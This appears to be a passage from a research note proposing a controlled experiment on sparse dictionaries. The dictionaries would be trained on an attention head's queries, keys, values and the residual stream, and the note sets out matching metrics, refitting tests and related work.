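A controlled comparison would train four kinds of dictionary for one head, all with the same normalised residual stream as input. One kind would predict the head's queries, one its keys, one its values and one the residual stream itself. All the encoder directions would then lie in the full residual stream, so the ceiling of 0.29 would not apply. The dictionaries should have the same number of latents, the same training tokens in the same order and the same L0, preferably at several levels up to 32. Dead latents reduce a dictionary's effective size, so the number of live latents should also be similar.

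With five seeds for each target, there are 10 pairs of dictionaries with the same target and 25 pairs for any two different targets. If $m_{KK}$, $m_{RR}$ and $m_{KR}$ are the average shares of matching latents for key–key, residual–residual and key–residual pairs, the difference due to the target is

$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}(m_{KK} + m_{RR}) - m_{KR}$$

Suppose 40% of latents match between two key dictionaries and 60% match between two residual dictionaries. If 45% match between a key and a residual dictionary, $\Delta$ is only 5 percentage points, and variation between seeds explains most of the mismatch. If 10% match, $\Delta$ is 40 points.

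Matching would still not show whether the head could use one dictionary's features in place of another's. For that, one could keep a dictionary's activities $f_m$ fixed and fit new output directions $g_m$ for a different target, for example

$$\hat k_j = c + \sum_m f_m(x_j)\, g_m$$

with $f_m$ from the value dictionary. The test for queries and keys is the KL divergence of the attention pattern on new text, and the test for values is the error in the head's output with the true pattern. If value features predict the pattern as well as key features from another seed do, the head scores and moves tokens using much the same information, even if few latents match. If they do much worse, the two readings need different features. Dictionaries with random encoders would show how much of the performance comes from the refitting alone.

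The pattern test should include key dictionaries trained on the attention pattern as well as on squared error, since dictionaries trained on squared error can miss small features that the head uses. Li's removal test could then check individual matches by measuring the change in the attention pattern instead of the change in the model's output. For one layer of GPT-2 Small, five seeds would require 180 dictionaries for queries, keys and values, plus five for the residual stream. Varying L0 or the training loss would require more.

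No published study appears to have run this comparison. Makelov and colleagues trained dictionaries on queries, keys and values, but did not match their latents with those of a residual-stream SAE. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) is closer in design. It trains SAEs at the same site to match either the activation or the model's later computation, and repeats some runs with a second seed. Neither target is a single head's queries, keys or values.
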